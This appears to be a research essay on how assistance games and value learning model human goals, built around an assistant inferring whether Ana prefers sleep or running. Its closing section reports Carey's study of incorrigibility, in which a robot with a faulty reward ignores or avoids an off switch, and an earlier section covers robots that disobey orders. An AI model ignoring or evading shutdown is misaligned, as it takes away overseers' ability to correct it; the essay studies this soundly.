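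Now suppose that the assistant considers the mechanism too. It starts, as in Orseau and colleagues' test, with a probability of one half for the mechanism and one half for the agents, shared equally between them. After ten mornings the mechanism has a probability of 96 per cent. Snoozing out of habit is no evidence about what Ana wants, so within that 96 per cent the chance that she prefers sleep stays where it began, at one half. The probability that she prefers sleep is then

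0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.52

The assistant can explain Ana's mornings much better but has learned almost nothing about what she wants. The probability that she prefers sleep rises to 0.59 after two mornings, but more data then lower it, and after sixty mornings it is back at 0.50. The starting odds do not matter much. If all three explanations start at one third, then after ten mornings the probability of the mechanism is 0.925 and the probability that she prefers sleep is 0.54.

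Better agent models alone would not be enough for the assistant to learn whether Ana prefers sleep. A model of her as a sleep-lover who snoozes with probability 0.9 fits as well as the mechanism, but so does a model of her as a weak-willed runner who snoozes equally often. With both in the comparison, the probability that she prefers sleep returns to one half. Other evidence about her wants, such as what she tells her friends, might help, because the mechanism in this calculation explains only the snoozing. But a thorough re-description would treat her conversation as a mechanism too.

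### Why goals might survive

Dennett's Martians, who predict a stockbroker from physics alone, are the extreme case of re-description. *Real Patterns* (1991) explains why the agent-level pattern they miss is real. Dennett argues that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every bit, even if the description gets some details wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Applying the rule to each cell predicts the grid perfectly. But some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move diagonally across the grid, and an observer who knows this can work out where a glider will be in a hundred steps with hardly any calculation, provided nothing hits it. One could even build a chess-playing computer out of such cells and predict its next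 move by asking what a good player would do, which takes far less calculation than applying the rule to each cell.

All real learners have limited memory and time, so they have good reason to look for shortcuts like these. Their data are limited too. A log of alarms contains nothing about Ana's sleep cycles, so a machine trained on it could not learn to use those cycles to predict her. Dennett also thought that anyone who hopes to learn from people what they know has to treat them as knowing things, and this applies to a predictor that reads what people write. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further, arguing that human values are a *natural abstraction*, a high-level concept that many different learners would form.

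These points count against the idea that a learner will soon describe people as clouds of particles. They count less strongly against the idea that it will describe people as crude mechanisms. The rule "tone in, thumb out" takes less memory and time than an account of Ana's plans, and an equally simple rule beat both agents in the calculation. Dennett allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact that settles which is right. So the agent-level pattern can be real even if a given learner uses a different one.

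A mechanism may also have goals among its parts. Psychologists often model how people learn from reward with the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value a person expects from an option, r is the reward just received, and α sets how fast expectations change. If α is 0.5 and an option's V starts at 0.5, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.75, and getting no reward the next time lowers it to 0.375. The person usually picks the option with the higher V. One could call this a mechanism, but it still includes which option the person expects to be better. A helpful machine could use that information, so describing the person this way would lose nothing needed for value learning.

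The difficulty is deciding what r stands for. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out points and assumes that people want them, but Ana gets no points for what she does in the morning. If r stands for a warm bed, the rule describes someone who is learning to enjoy her mornings, and if it stands for fitness, someone who is failing to learn. Even if a machine found a quantity like V inside its model of her, somebody would still have to say what that quantity measures.

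### Machines that predict people

Current language models tend to treat people as more rational agents than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which several models from early 2024 predicted what people would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical question might offer 5 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option of higher expected value, while the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, when it reasoned step by step, had a correlation of 0.94. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

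Liu and colleagues also tested how the models infer what people want from what they choose. Someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others probably likes it a lot. The models compared 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet, and GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. Like the models, people assume that others are more rational than they really are.

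This is the opposite of re-description, since the models explained people by their wants and overestimated how well people pursue them. It is limited evidence about what a better predictor would do, because the models had learned from text in which people explain one another this way, and the questions prompted such answers. The models also predicted people's choices in the gambles poorly.

Two papers from January 2026 partly update this evidence, though they study models' own choices rather than their predictions of people. In the experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models built to reason step by step maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's, while their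 answers to questions about beliefs are often rational.

Training a language model on people's actual choices corrects the excess of rationality, but leaves open what description replaces it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, scoring it only on how well it predicted those choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants better than specialist psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. On average, it gave the choice a person really made a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialist models (geometric averages, calculated from the published negative log likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56). Many of the specialist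 models contain a variable for what a person values, so a system trained for accuracy alone did better than explicit descriptions of people as agents.

That does not show that Centaur lacks such a description. Binz and colleagues largely leave how it represents people to future work, but other researchers have found signs that part of its success comes from something like a habit rule. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, and reports that it beats the specialist models even without being told what the task is. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on all four.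 When they removed everything except the letters that people had pressed, it still beat those models on two of the four. The letters contain no information about prizes or options, so Centaur was not basing those predictions on what people were trying to get. It predicted better with the full text, so it was not relying on the letters alone when it had that text.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rule of this kind can predict choices well but simulate a player poorly. In one of its tasks, a player chooses between two options that pay off 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the odds swap halfway through. Players seldom switch, so "the player will do the same as last time" is right on most turns. But a simulated player who follows that rule tends to stay with the old option after the swap. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated reward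 learner better than Llama did, but when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama adapted more like the learner. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played a different game about as well as people and explored in a similar way, but Namazova and colleagues found that its play in that game differed substantially from people's.

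For Ana's assistant, the rule "same as yesterday" would be right on nearly all of the sixty mornings and useless on the day she moves to a flat beside a park. High accuracy on old data therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy after a change. But this also counts against the stronger form of Steiner's argument. The rule fails after the swap because it ignores the player's goal, so training on enough such changes would favor a learner that tracks that goal.

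Many of Centaur's critics in psychology complain that it has too little mechanism. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no account of memory, learning or attention. They expect that the same method could fit almost any data with some regularity, including behaviour that no human would show, such as repeating actions that never bring a reward. They want a mechanism that explains how people think. But Centaur is mechanistic in the broad sense that matters for value learning, since on its face it turns a record of past events into a probability for the next response.

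Predictors like Centaur can also help researchers find accounts of behaviour that people can read. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people counted the positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit in which lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and saw that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) and found readable models that predicted such choices about as well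 as the randomness in them allows. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological models as short programs, has matched or beaten Centaur without further training.

These results are the best evidence that a model can predict people accurately while still describing them as having goals. The weighted average gives each product a score and assumes that people want the better one, and it is no less accurate than a network with 70 billion parameters. However, the researchers were looking for this kind of description, and people's goal in the task was obvious. The results show that a good agent-level description can exist alongside a good predictor, but not whether the predictor would develop one unaided.

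Including what people say while they decide can change which model best predicts their choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used GeCCo on 72 people who reasoned aloud while choosing between gambles. Adding the spoken reasoning to the choice data produced programs that predicted new choices better on average, and for 69.4 per cent of the people the best program belonged to a different family. The researchers do not report how often the family would change between two runs on the same data, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Two of the three main families calculate how much each gamble is worth to the person, and the third applies if-then rules. The researchers emphasise a shift between the two that calculate worth, which is a change from one agent-level description to another and does not show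 that adding speech replaces a mechanistic description with an agent-level one.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (November 2026) addresses the problem that a program can predict choices well and still misrepresent the thinking behind them. Its method, DisCo, adds explicit checks on a program's structure to the search, and in the experiments these checks were critical for recovering a psychologically meaningful account. To use such a check on Ana, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a plausible account of her, and whether it must include something she wants.

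## How does an assistance game fix the human model in advance?

An assistance game contains a variable for what the human wants, so a machine that plays one must model the human as wanting something. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the game with eight parts. The right-hand column gives them for a simplified version of Ana's alarm.

| Part | Meaning | Ana's alarm |
|---|---|---|
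| S | Possible situations | The time, and whether Ana is in bed |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Press snooze, get up, answer a question |
| Aᴿ | The machine's actions | Stay silent, ask Ana, call a friend to ring her doorbell |
| T | The probability of each next situation, given the current one and both actions | How likely Ana is to be up at ten past six |
| Θ | Possible goals, each written θ | Prefers sleep, prefers running |
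| R | The shared reward, which depends on the situation, both actions and θ | What the morning is worth to Ana |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities for situations and goals | Even odds on the two goals |
| γ | How much later rewards count | Close to 1 |

Only the human sees θ. At each step the human and the machine each choose an action, see what the other has done and receive the same reward. The machine always aims to maximise the human's reward, and it learns over time what that reward depends on. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine that watched people get coffee in the morning and adopted the rewards it inferred would try to get coffee for itself.

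The machine keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible goal. When the human takes an action a in situation s, the machine updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, which has the same role here as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the machine can play optimally using only the current situation and its belief about the reward, so Ana's assistant could delete its log of past mornings once it had used them to update that belief.

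The eight parts do not include the human model, so the designer has to add it. One option is to assume that the human plays their half of the best possible pair of policies. That would require the human and the machine to agree on a joint strategy before the game starts, which is infeasible according to the paper. The other option is to write down or learn some other policy for the human and train the machine to respond to it.

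### Why the machine would ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a small assistance game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose Ana's assistant is considering calling the friend, and the doorbell is worth 1 to her if she wants to run and −1 if she wants to sleep. The assistant puts the probability that she wants to run at 60 per cent.

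| What the assistant does | Expected value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Calls the friend without asking | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks, if Ana always answers according to what she wants | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Asks, if she does so 70 per cent of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Asks, if she says yes 70 per cent of the time whatever she wants | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Less reliable answers reduce the advantage. If Ana answered correctly less than 60 per cent of the time, the assistant would do better to call the friend without asking. Some people should not get the final say. The paper's example is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

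The bottom row shows the game under mechanistic re-description, where the assistant treats Ana's answer as a chance event in its environment, with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on her goal. It might predict very accurately how often she says yes, but it would learn nothing from her answer about whether to call the friend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with such a model never has a positive reason to defer. In the original game, the assistant asks only because its model of Ana links her answers to what she wants.

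The machine also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. If it is sure what an action is worth, leaving the decision to a human who sometimes makes mistakes can only lower the expected reward. How long the machine keeps asking therefore depends on how quickly it can become sure using its human model.

### How much a snooze counts

The usual human model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

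P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), summed over all available actions a′

Q is the value, to someone with goal θ, of an action and its later consequences. The number β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose Ana's preferred option, whichever it is, is worth 1 more to her than the other. She then chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). The assistant starts with even odds on which option she prefers and sees her snooze three times.

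| β | Snoozes if she prefers sleep | Snoozes if she prefers running | Belief that she prefers sleep, after three snoozes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Each snooze multiplies the odds that she prefers sleep by e^β, which is about 2.3 at β = 0.85 and 7.4 at β = 2. After the same three snoozes, the assistant with β = 0.85 assigns a 7 per cent chance that she would rather run, and the assistant with β = 2 assigns about 0.25 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of β.

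Ana's behaviour cannot determine β. If she prefers sleep and snoozes on 70 per cent of mornings, her record fits a β of 0.85 with a value gap of 1 just as well as a β of 0.425 with a gap of 2. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so it makes no sense to call a β too high or too low until someone has fixed that scale.

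There is a better argument for the exponential form itself. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference d between their values, and not on what else is available. Call that ratio ψ(d). If option A is better than B by d₁, and B is better than C by d₂, then multiplying the ratio of A to B by the ratio of B to C must give the ratio of A to C:

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

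If better options are always more likely to be chosen, only functions of the form e^(βd) satisfy this equation. The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It requires at least three options, so it does not establish the formula for Ana's choice between snoozing and getting up. Pitis uses it to argue how an artificial agent should choose, and does not claim that people choose this way.

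The assumption about other options fails when some of them are near-duplicates. Suppose Ana's phone starts accepting the spoken word "snooze" as well as the button. The formula now counts three options, two of which are ways of staying in bed. At β = 0.85, each snooze then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and three snoozes bring the assistant's belief to 0.85 instead of 0.93, though nothing about Ana has changed. The standard remedy is to group similar options and divide probability among the groups first, then within each group, but someone has to decide which options are similar.

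Designers normally set one β for all the human feedback a system learns from. For Ana's assistant, this would make a single "yes, wake me" count as much as one snooze, if her answer also makes a difference of 1 to her. After two snoozes no single answer could change what the assistant does, so it would have no reason to ask. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β, so that feedback counts for less where it is less likely to reflect what people want. A designer could use a β of 3 for Ana's answers and 0.85 for her snoozes. The assistant would then still have reason to ask after three snoozes, which add up to 2.55, but not after four, which add up to 3.4. With a β of 2 for snoozes, it would stop asking after the second. Choosing these numbers means making a normative assumption about how far to believe what Ana says over what she does.

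Setting β as high as possible is not a good default, even for a careful person. In a simulation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human steers a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards are, and the robot then acts alone. The robot's regret was lowest when it assumed the human was moderately rational. When it assumed random steering, it learned nothing. When it assumed perfect steering, many different goals would have produced the same path, and the human had no way to show it which one was right.

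### A human model learned from players

A machine in an assistance game has to plan for every situation and every belief it might come to hold, which quickly becomes too much to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Its method also works with human models that are not perfectly rational. But games with more than about twenty possible goals remained intractable until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for one with over 10^400 possible goals.

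The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where players build by placing and breaking blocks. The human sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. Each correct block placed or removed earns both players one point, and each mistake loses them one. Assistants trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks they placed were wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing.

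AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and chooses moves by simulating what might follow. AssistanceZero's neural network has four outputs. The first suggests promising actions and the second estimates future reward, as in AlphaZero. The third gives a probability for each type of block at each place in the finished house, and the fourth predicts what the human will do next. When the program simulates a sequence of moves, it draws the human's actions from this prediction and scores the result by averaging over the houses the human might be building.

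Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human that had learned by imitating real players. Alone, the simulated human completed 70.8 per cent of the house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero's help, the two completed 79.8 per cent, and the simulated human placed or broke 158 blocks. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, an expert human helper's at 4.0, and that of an assistant trained to imitate the expert at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would often break the other wrong ones itself.

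Before the study with real players, the researchers compared eight human models. The table shows four of them. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted real players' actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO to maximise reward, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
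| Trained by AlphaZero to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of real players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The models that maximised reward built far faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Imitation predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined model, piKL, starts from what an imitator would do and searches for actions that also earn more reward. When the researchers trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reward-maximising models the worst.

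The most successful human model was partly learned. Laidlaw and colleagues assumed that players were trying to complete the house, and learned the rest of the model from 18 recorded sessions with five people. They also tuned a number that balances imitation against planning, much as β balances randomness against rationality, until the model built about as fast as real players.

The experimenters could do this because they had given the players their blueprints, so they knew the goal behind each recording and could see how people with that goal behave. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem does not arise under those conditions, but Ana's log doesn't include her goal.

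### Treating the person as a teacher

In the simplest use of Boltzmann rationality, people act as if the machine were not there. In an assistance game, they can often do better by teaching the machine, because they share in whatever it achieves later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a game about office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

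Suppose that θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot learns that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumes every action is the human's best move in isolation will misread people who are trying to inform it this way.

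*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applied the idea to a simulated kitchen, where a robot helps a human cook a recipe that only the human knows. In one case, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects the human to teach it concludes that the human wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear. When there were four possible recipes and the human was only moderately noisy (β of 2.5 or 5), robots that expected teaching succeeded much more often than robots that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

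Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculated how much a robot can miss if it does not expect the human to teach it. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and each player will place one more. The robot is considering two shapes, a wide one that needs both remaining blocks at the side and a tall one that needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side.

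Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this. Someone who wanted the tall shape and was working alone could start with either block, so the robot expects a block at the side from them half the time. If b is the robot's starting belief in the wide shape, its new belief is

b′ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.25 this comes to 0.4, so the robot still thinks the tall shape more likely and completes it by putting its own block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and still finished the tall one. When b is below one third, no single action by the human can get the wide shape built. A higher β does not help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the limit for a perfectly rational human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling* and describe the robot as incorrigible in the short term, meaning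 that the human cannot correct it in time.

The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the human to take the robot's reactions into account. If a person wants the tall shape and knows that the robot reasons as above, with some randomness in its choices, they have a reason to start with a block on top. That block would leave the robot in no doubt about the tall shape, while a block at the side might lead it to add another at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape still has to start at the side. A second robot that expects people to reason like this can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that the human wants the wide shape.

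The size of the effect depends on the settings. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. If b = 0.25 and the first robot's β is 1, the robot follows a block at the side with another at the side about 40 per cent of the time, and a block on top with another on top about 12 per cent of the time. The person who wants the tall shape can then expect a reward of 1.76 from starting at the top and 1.20 from starting at the side. When the second robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to about 0.55 if it assumes a human β of 2, and to about 0.86 if it assumes 5. As the assumed β grows without limit, the belief approaches 1.

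Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own best signals, shared with no other goal, and sending a signal does not itself reduce the human's reward. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, since it has infinitely many goals but only three signals, and the signal in the example reduced the human's reward by 0.02. The proof also covers only the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. When b is below one third and the first robot's choices are nearly deterministic, the human's two options differ so little in value that β must be very large for the human to choose reliably between them.

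Earlier critics objected that a robot which expects teaching depends more on having the right human model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if the model is inaccurate. They base this on calculations, not on tests with human players. A person who wanted the tall shape but absent-mindedly put the first block at the side would get the wide one. Ana's assistant might make a similar mistake if it assumed she was teaching it, and read each of her sixty snoozes as a message that she wants to sleep.

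### Learning to cooperate from rewards

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the assistant needs no model of the human. The human and the assistant play the same short game T times. In each round, the human sees the current goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward they both receive.

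There are too many possible strategies for the players to try them all. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the players earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

regret = α × (best possible total) − (actual total)

They give efficient algorithms for which this regret, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the growth slows to √T, which is the best possible rate. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction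 higher than 1 − 1/e unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

The assistant's part is simple. For each action the human can take, it keeps a separate record of how much reward its own responses have earned, and it adapts when the pattern changes. It needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward it received. The human's part is much harder, because in each round the human has to compute a good plan for both players from all the goals so far and then follow the human's half of it. The plan must also change rarely enough for the assistant to adapt.

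This design still relies on a human model. Its guarantee holds only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm, which is a stronger assumption about behaviour than Boltzmann rationality. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round. If Ana's phone could measure what each morning had been worth to her, it could try both letting her sleep and waking her, and compare the results. But it has only her snoozes and what she tells it, so it still needs a human model.

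## What happens when the assumed human model is wrong?

Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people behave *misspecification*. In an assistance game, this can happen in several ways. Ana's assistant might assume that her choices are more consistent than they are. It might overlook a bias, such as her tendency to choose the nearest reward. Or it might apply its model to something other than Ana alone, such as Ana and a partner who sometimes presses snooze for her.

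### The wrong amount of noise

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can obey or disobey the order it receives at each step. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does what it thinks best. If its human model is right, it earns at least as much reward on average as a robot that always obeys, and more if the person sometimes gives a bad order. All of the extra reward comes from the steps on which it disobeys.

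If the robot picks whichever rewards make the orders most probable, a wrong noise level need not affect what it does. In the model, the probability of an order depends only on the rewards divided by the noise, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise estimates rewards twice as large, and the same action is still best. A robot that also considers how probable each goal was beforehand does better when its model is right, but a wrong noise level can change its actions, because the noise level sets how much weight each order gets relative to those starting probabilities.

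In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a similar result for learners with unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. Using a β of 2 instead of 0.85 changed how soon Ana's assistant stopped asking, but not which goal it favoured.

### The wrong bias

Other errors are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner only has to identify the best policy, and not rank all the others, the Boltzmann model works for anyone whose most likely action in each situation is the best one for them. Ana fails this condition if she would rather run but snoozes on most mornings. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification.

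In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared learners given a correct model of a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further off. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

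Assuming nearly the right bias can also lead to a large error. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error in the assumed discount rate, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of all policies and 1 means the reverse ranking. The same is true of a small error about how actions change the world. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a learner with almost the right discount rate would get almost the right ranking of policies.

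The proof uses rewards that cancel out at only one discount rate. Suppose the assistant assumes that Ana values a reward one step later at 95 per cent of its full value. It could add 950 to her reward for getting out of bed and subtract 1,000 at the next step. Since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, this changes none of its predictions. But if her true figure is 94 per cent, the two changes are worth 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10 to her, more than the 8 she gets from the run, and larger changes would produce larger errors.

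Few people would believe that Ana has such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. They also prove that small errors about the behaviour itself can reverse the inferred ranking, under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. Someone who snoozes on 51 per cent of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who snoozes on 49 per cent, but the learner infers opposite preferences. The mistake does little harm if Ana hardly cares either way, but an erratic person who cares a great deal would behave the same way.

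Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the human model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof needs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data. If, roughly speaking, raising the reward for an option never makes the person less likely to choose it, the average error is at most proportional to the error in the human model:

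average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (error in the human model)

Here c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. For Lunar Lander, they trained a program to imitate ten human players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner then had to infer the pad's position from the imitator's play. Its estimates improved steadily as its human model moved from a near-perfect player towards the imitator.

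Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and measures error in a misleading way. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for running are only 0.02 apart, yet they call for opposite actions. Also, the learner in these experiments had to estimate only a single number. The results are good evidence that better human models help with narrow questions, but a learner that has to infer everything Ana wants can go wrong in many more ways.

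### How more data can make things worse

Suppose that Ana would rather run but is weak-willed, and gets up on only 40 per cent of mornings. Her assistant's model of her doesn't include weakness of will. It assumes that she snoozes on 70 per cent of mornings if she prefers sleep and 30 per cent if she prefers running, and it starts by treating the two preferences as equally likely.

| Mornings | Snoozes | Belief that she prefers sleep |
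|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 36 | 0.99996 |

Each snooze multiplies the odds that she prefers sleep by 7/3, and each time she gets up divides them by the same number. Since she snoozes more often than not, the odds keep growing. After n mornings they are about

exp(n × (D_run − D_sleep))

where D is the mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between how often Ana snoozes and how often the model expects someone with that goal to snooze. Neither goal has to fit well. The assistant becomes certain of whichever fits less badly, and here that is the wrong one.

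### Mistaking behaviour for teaching

A machine can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared a literal robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they choose actions to inform it. They proved that a literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching:

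U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot)

U is the reward that the person and the robot share. The first step holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot. The second holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a person who isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan then used data from sixty people who had moved a figure across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some people played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their path. The literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately in both groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were teaching.

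One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teachers. In simulations, this much variation cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot. But the pedagogic robot still did better than the literal robot in those simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

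Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pedagogic robots by arguing that they give people more control, but this does not refute the finding that these robots misread real people more often.

### Machines that ignore correction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine has reason to let people switch it off, but their proof assumes that the machine's beliefs about the goal are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), where CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, examines what happens when those beliefs are wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the person has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it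 about the goal. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 they can win at most in any one game.

Carey then added an off switch that the person can use before the loss occurs, and tried several ways of making the robot respect it.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the person gain on average? |
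|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | No |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids it | No |
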